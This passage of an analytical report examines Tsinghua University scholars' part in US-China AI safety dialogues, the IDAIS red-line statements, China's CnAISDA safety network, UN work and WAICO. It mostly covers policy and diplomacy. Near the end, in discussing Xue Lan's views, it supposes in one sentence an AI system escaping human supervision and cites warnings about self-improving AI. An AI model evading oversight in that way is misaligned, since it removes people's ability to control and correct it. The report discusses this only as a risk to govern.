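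The London texts also show why the glossary work is useful. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference does not affect the recommendations, but a similar error could matter in an agreement with numerical thresholds.

The table separates Xue, the college's dean, from signatories at other Tsinghua units. It draws mainly on the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

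| Meeting | Xue Lan | Other Tsinghua signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Did not sign | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Yao, Zhang |
| Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Yao, Tang Jie, He Tianxing; lists disagree about Zhang |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Yao, Zhang, Xu Wei, He Tianxing |
| London, April 2026 | Unclear | Yao, Zhang |

FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Zhang as a Venice signatory, but the IDAIS list does not. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang but not Xue, though this does not prove he was absent.

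Xue is the only one of these people known to hold a post at Schwarzman College. Yao heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, and Zhang founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Both helped start IDAIS before Xue signed any of its statements, so Tsinghua would have had a large role without him. The signature lists put Xue's title at the college before his I-AIIG title, which could make the college look more involved than it was. The college is not named as a host or partner of any of the five meetings.

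### Fu Ying, Kissinger and the official talks of 2024

Fu Ying signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, whose signatory lists give no affiliation for her. In her published views, she is pessimistic about military competition but supports common rules. In the early years of the CISS-Brookings dialogue, she told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable and that countries therefore needed a way to govern it. She proposed an inclusive international committee to develop norms. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China.

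Her early position does not necessarily conflict with the Beijing red lines, which cover weapons of mass destruction and certain dangerous abilities but would not ban every military use of AI. A government could accept the red lines and still build AI-guided drones.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was more directly connected to the college's scholarship programme because he sat on the Schwarzman Scholars advisory board. In July 2023, aged 100, he visited Beijing and met President Xi Jinping. That October he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an essay on AI arms control in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that nuclear arms control offers lessons for AI but cannot simply be copied, because private companies lead AI development and software is much harder to count than missiles. They wanted the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers in person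 and then appoint a group of experts from both countries to advise them.

Xi and President Joe Biden met in California the following month and agreed to government talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024. No public evidence links Schwarzman College to the Geneva talks. The sequence of events suggests a connection, but Kissinger had dealt with China's leaders since 1971 and could reach them without the scholarship board.

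CISS has a better claim to have prepared the ground for official talks, though the results were disappointing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who takes part in the track-two dialogue, called the 2024 official meeting "shambolic" and said that the two governments had arrived with different expectations. This happened despite nearly five years of unofficial talks. Sun Chenghao of CISS was more positive and considered the meeting a cautious but meaningful step.

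In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. The American glossary had included a definition of "meaningful human control" since August, so the track-two experts were working on a closely related question, but this does not show that they suggested the agreement.

### Government summits and China's 2023 initiative

The British government held the first major intergovernmental summit on advanced AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, according to China Daily. The Ditchley scientists released their statement on the eve of the summit, giving Yao and Zhang a part in the public debate around it. There is little evidence that Tsinghua scholars shaped the negotiations.

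The clearest Tsinghua connection at Seoul was through Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that joined the companies' safety commitments. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua professor who later signed the Venice statement, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already signed the Beijing one. People in the IDAIS network therefore worked at a company that accepted voluntary limits, but the decision was Zhipu's, not the university's.

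China had set out its own position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023. It supports human control of AI, testing according to risk, and a larger role for the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive technological blocs and defends every country's right to develop AI, two points aimed largely at American restrictions.

Tsinghua scholars have generally built on this position instead of challenging it. I-AIIG and Alibaba, for example, also favoured a larger role for the UN in their joint report. In her 2026 essay, Xiao cited Beijing's governance initiatives as evidence that China is open to dialogue, though she did not name this one. Sun recommended putting US-Chinese cooperation on AI into UN programmes and denied that he wanted the two powers to govern AI alone. These proposals are reasonable, but they do not test whether China's conduct matches the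 initiative.

### Did the dialogues influence governments?

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim about IDAIS's influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. Zhang co-founded the dialogues and gave no example of such a policy there, so his claim needs independent support.

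Some evidence suggests that the scientists' ideas had a realistic route to policymakers. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They met senior officials again in Shanghai in 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites both the Ditchley and Beijing statements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and counted him, Fu and Yao among the experts with strong government connections.

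The unofficial talks had a route to Chinese policymakers, but that does not show that they changed a decision. China's initiative already called for human control of AI, and Xi announced it on the day the Ditchley meeting opened, according to the dates in the ITU report. The first IDAIS statement therefore cannot have been its source. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* treated this as significant but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same technical failures as the international AI safety community. Party writing also used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

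Sceptics point out that the dialogues bind no one, which nobody disputes. Edelman, who defends them, says that governments have "total deniability" about the results. He regards this as useful because experts can explore ideas that officials cannot yet support and rarely have time to discuss at such length. But governments are also free to praise a proposal and then ignore it.

Sceptics also suspect that the talks serve state messaging. Xiao's essay gives them some grounds, because she presents China as open to cooperation and asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no comparable demand of Beijing. I-AIIG's partly national purpose adds to the concern.

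The IDAIS statements are harder to dismiss as messaging. Their Chinese signatories endorsed independent audits, powers to stop development and international verification, all of which would constrain Chinese companies and perhaps the Chinese state. But they risked little by signing while no government had to comply. A better test would be whether they press for those measures in China when a major Chinese developer or ministry objects.

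Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao had recommended communication about major incidents, and the Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting. The resemblance is encouraging for supporters of track-two talks, but officials could easily have reached the same idea without those talks, since rivals have used hotlines since the Cold War.

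## China's AI safety network, the UN and contact with Washington, 2025 to 2026

### A safety network instead of a safety institute

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI, in some cases including catastrophic ones. Britain and the United States created theirs as new agencies inside government. In China, a group of leading research institutions instead launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The official list of summit side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*.

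The founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. CAICT and CCID, two research bodies that specialise in the technology industry, are also members.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) note in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the body's Chinese name means "network", which describes it better than the looser translation "association". As of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship with the state remained unclear.

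CnAISDA's main task is to represent China in dealings with safety institutes abroad. After a 2024 Communist Party decision called for an "AI safety supervision system", many observers expected a body that would test advanced models at home. CnAISDA is not equipped for that, but its members do such work under their own names. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with evaluations of Chinese and foreign models that used the British institute's software. CnAISDA's lack of a budget is a reason to doubt China's interest, but its decentralised structure is not, since Canada and France also have decentralised institutes.

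Elmgren and colleagues call Tsinghua the network's organisational hub. CnAISDA's official address and telephone number are at the university, and at least three of the seven leaders they name work there: Xue, Andrew Yao and Xu Wei. Fu Ying is CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. Because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government did not have to choose among institutions with competing claims to lead on AI safety.

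The same three researchers became more guarded during 2025. In June, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the network's emergence "a pivotal moment" for China's governance of advanced AI. Four months later, they found that the network had taken little substantive action against risks of global scale. Their evidence included safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024 and that CnAISDA reissued, slightly expanded, in July 2025. DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, was missing from the second round. A reader's comment under the later article disputes this, describing the second document as a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. Either way, the commitments are voluntary, and CnAISDA has no evident means of enforcing them.

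### Paris and New Delhi

The network held its first public event on 11 February 2025, an official side event of the Paris summit organised by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and I-AIIG. I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000. Four of the eight principal speakers came from Tsinghua. Xue chaired the meeting and presented CnAISDA as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which ties the network to state policy.

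The theme was progress in AI technology and its application, an odd choice for the debut of a safety body. Wei Liang of CAICT described China's industrial standards, and Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory at China's industry ministry, covered AI in farming, business and medicine. The strongest call for regulation came from an American guest, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. He wanted powerful AI systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as new drugs do.

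The event did produce a document, which MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) describes as a six-point initiative on international cooperation and inclusive development. According to Elmgren and colleagues, CnAISDA calls in its founding text for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The text does not set any thresholds. The proposal is close to the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which several of the same people had signed.

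The next month, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with listed bodies or transferring technology to them. The listing does not forbid ordinary conversation, but in a technical field it is unclear where conversation becomes technology transfer, so an American researcher might well decide that talking to a CnAISDA member is not worth the legal risk.

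CnAISDA had no comparable moment at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says China sent a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements than in Paris, and suggests the Chinese New Year holiday as one reason.

I-AIIG was more visible at the New Delhi summit than the network. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Liang Zheng served as the Chinese expert in a working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher, travelled with the Chinese delegation. This was a more direct route into intergovernmental work than any of the unofficial dialogues offered. It's hard to know what Liang's advice changed, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention the most advanced AI systems or their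 risks.

### Work with the United Nations

I-AIIG's most lasting link with the UN is a research hub that it hosts for the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's academic arm. The two institutions first signed a memorandum of understanding, which UNU's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, mentioned in a video address to I-AIIG's forum at a World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Marwala and Yang Bin of Tsinghua later signed the agreement that established the hub. Liang coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. According to AI Spectrum India, the hub's priorities are to monitor risks, develop ways to evaluate the ethics of AI, and train policymakers and young leaders, particularly in developing countries.

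The hub gives the partnership a permanent home and named staff. So far its most visible work has been helping to organise events. In a related project, UNU and the Nordic Innovation Center run a global youth competition for AI projects in education, social innovation and sustainable development, with I-AIIG as the only academic partner.

Xue has also contributed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the UN General Assembly set up for governments and other interested parties. At a preparatory consultation in March 2026, he argued that preventing risks and promoting development belong to the same agenda, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). He also called for national and regional rules to be more interoperable, so that they can differ but still work together. His remarks were part of the preparations, but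 the account does not show that they changed the Dialogue's design.

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The same day, I-AIIG and the Geneva-based Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event for nearly 200 people. The speakers included China's deputy ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Kenya's technology envoy and Stuart Russell. According to I-AIIG (2026), Xue objected to excluding scientists from research because of their nationality. He proposed "safe zones" where researchers from rival countries could work together on AI safety, and more money for partnerships and exchanges.

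The safe zones are the most useful of these ideas because they address the uncertainty that the Entity List creates. But they would require a government to promise that certain research will not bring legal trouble, and Xue did not explain how to separate safety research from work that also makes AI more capable. For instance, testing whether a model can hack a network produces knowledge that an attacker could use.

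I-AIIG reported no agreement, research project or joint publication from the side event. Separately, a UN scientific panel released a preliminary report on AI at the Dialogue that day. Two days later, Xue moderated a closed-door roundtable that I-AIIG held in Geneva for more than 40 people. I-AIIG (2026) says participants discussed safety testing and the interests of developing countries, but again reports no agreement, project or publication.

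On 23 September 2026, I-AIIG, the hub, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and two UNU bodies took part in a session at UNU's policy research centre in New York. ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* lists it among dozens of independently organised events around the General Assembly, including company receptions and youth workshops, so its official label is weak evidence of its standing with governments. The known result is a discussion of practical approaches to governance.

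### The Shanghai conference

I-AIIG held its fourth WAIC forum in four years on 18 July 2026. Several UN agencies supported the forum, which drew over 300 people. Xue launched a consultation draft of the *World AI Capacity Index* there, comparing 92 countries.

The index defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It covers six areas: knowledge creation, the spread of technology, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. AI development is ahead of governance in many countries, according to the index results reported in I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

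It makes sense for the measure to include governance, because a country with many models and no capable regulator is not well prepared. But depending on the weights, a strong industry could offset weak oversight in a single combined score, and the countries that most need to know about the weakness might not notice it. Publishing the six parts separately would avoid this problem.

Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, launched a framework at the same forum for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The framework sets out how to assess what agents can do, classify the threats and choose a policy response.

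That evening CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names four co-hosts, three of them at Tsinghua: I-AIIG, CISS and Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Yao introduced his team's work on automated safety testing, Xu Wei covered safety benchmarks, and Xue discussed how to assess national AI capability. More than 70 people took part, including members of British and American delegations. Seventeen months after its launch, the network still mainly held talks, but its members had more of their own technical work to discuss.

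### The regime complex and WAICO

Xue describes global AI governance as a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international institutions that govern one issue without a clear hierarchy. It includes the UN Dialogue, the AI summits, the safety institutes and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China initiated. WAICO opened in Shanghai in July 2026, after 29 countries had signed up.

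Institutions multiply partly because no single one has everything it needs. In an interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue said the UN has legitimacy because it has 193 members and can expose a country that ignores its decisions to moral condemnation. He added that many issues still have to be turned into concrete action. Different risks also call for different groups of countries. At the Paris side event, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Canadian think tank CIGI argued that controlling the most advanced AI depends on the few powers that build it, while deepfakes are largely a matter for domestic law.

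This arrangement leads to fragmentation, which Xue links to a loss of trust. It also results in the duplicated safety tests that I-AIIG and Alibaba want to end. A government can favour whichever forum has the weakest requirements, and a small country may not have enough diplomats to follow them all. Xue proposes keeping the UN at the centre, making the various rules interoperable, and having national safety research institutions work more closely together. He does not propose a single world regulator, which would be much harder to negotiate.

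WAICO fits this view awkwardly, because it adds another institution to a field that already has many. In the interview Xue acknowledged that some people may wonder whether it is meant to replace the UN in certain areas, and called that "a complete misconception". He said WAICO puts into practice what the UN agrees on.

Those who see WAICO as a rival to the UN have reasons for concern. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has much more AI capacity than most of the other founders, which are largely developing countries. If WAICO wrote its own technical standards or became its members' main source of AI assistance, they would need the UN less. China's diplomacy has also been uneven. IAPS observed that China's delegation leader in New Delhi promoted global governance and the Shanghai conference without mentioning WAICO.

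Xue's argument is plausible for training and infrastructure, where the UN has little money and another provider would be welcome. It is weaker for rules and standards, where a second body can easily produce a second set. WAICO is still too new to judge by its record. A useful sign would be whether it adopts UN standards or issues competing ones.

WAICO may compete more with Washington than with the UN, because China and the United States are offering AI to the same countries and both expect to benefit commercially. At the New Delhi summit, the United States rejected global governance of AI and urged countries to adopt American chips and models under local control. Xue said that China's help to developing countries would create growth opportunities for Chinese companies.

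### Xue's views on risk in 2026

The interview first appeared at the end of July in People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The questions were friendly, and Xue praised Xi's foresight and the Party's capacity to learn. Criticism of Chinese policy was unlikely in that setting. His warnings about AI are more informative, because the Party was willing to print them in its own newspaper.

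He divided the risks into three classes: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning. Both it and misuse had already begun to emerge, he said, but systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. At the Shanghai meeting that month, Yao also named misuse and loss of control, but his third category was "cognitive erosion". Xue is less worried about cognitive erosion because he thinks people who learn to master AI tools and stay curious will keep their abilities.

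Xue accepted the popular description of AI as a partner but insisted that humanity "must retain ultimate control". He was particularly concerned about AI that improves itself without human engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided" because nobody could then know how capable it might become. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described this danger but did not say whether he favoured a pause or how one might operate. This leaves a gap in his position, because avoiding a stage of development requires someone to recognise it in advance and have the power to stop, and companies in at least two rival countries would have to comply.

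In a speech at a Tsinghua conference the same year, he discussed why capable AI often makes little difference in practice. His argument, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, relies on the history of the car. For its first decade or two, the car was a toy for the rich. It changed society only after Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300 and after roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws had developed around it. He suggested that today's language models may be like the early engines.

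He gave the example of California, where regulators told him some years ago that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes. But they did not expect rapid adoption, because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed. In medicine, he said, the difficulty is deciding who takes responsibility when a patient's life is at stake.

Xue concluded that institutions, organisations and culture matter as much as technical capability. This is convincing for lorries and hospitals, where AI needs permission and cooperation to have an effect. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a system that escapes supervision would not need society to build supporting infrastructure first. The speech and the interview therefore support different policies. Slow adoption leaves time to adjust the rules, as in the agile governance that Xue has long promoted, but self-improving AI might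 not leave that time.

### Senator Sanders's panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on existential risks from AI and international cooperation. The speakers included Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue, and Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined online, and the panel lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

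Krueger thought that AI companies could build superintelligence within five years. Responsible Statecraft reported that Xue told the audience the international response to AI's dangers, including rapid job losses, had been "not very effective". In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), Xue says that the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China should change first. He was less consistent on this at home, where he ended his Tsinghua speech by describing a long-term competition among whole industrial and social systems, and how China could shape global technology.

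The event drew criticism before it began. Fox News pointed to both Chinese speakers' ties to the national expert committee, and to critics who believe Sanders's policies would weaken America against Beijing. The audience had good reason to want to know about those ties, but they do not make the speakers' technical claims false, and scholars with no influence in Beijing would have been less useful guests. The harder question for Sanders is whether Xue could have criticised Chinese policy in public if he had wanted to.

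### The official talks

President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing two weeks later. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. According to Brookings, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that only Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit.

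By July the two sides planned to meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that this would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. A source cited by Quartz (2026) said China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Domino Theory reported in early September that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies.

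Official contact took place that month, and the best evidence of its outcome is Lim and Kok's report that incident alerts were discussed. An alert system would be a modest but valuable result, narrower than the protocol Bessent had described. Exploring one is well short of agreeing on when a country must send an alert, who receives it and how much technical detail it contains.

Tsinghua's known connection to the talks is indirect. On 18 May, days after the summit, CISS held a seminar on where China and the United States could cooperate on advanced AI. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) records that Xiao Qian moderated it and that the participants included experts from CAICT and the Chinese military's National Defense University. The seminar could easily have helped officials prepare, but it is not evidence that anyone from Tsinghua took part in the negotiations.

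Tsinghua also gives Chinese leaders a way to reach foreign business. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's most senior officials, discussed AI with the advisory board of the university's School of Economics and Management. Although Schwarzman has a history with the board, the meeting was an activity of the business school, not of Schwarzman College.
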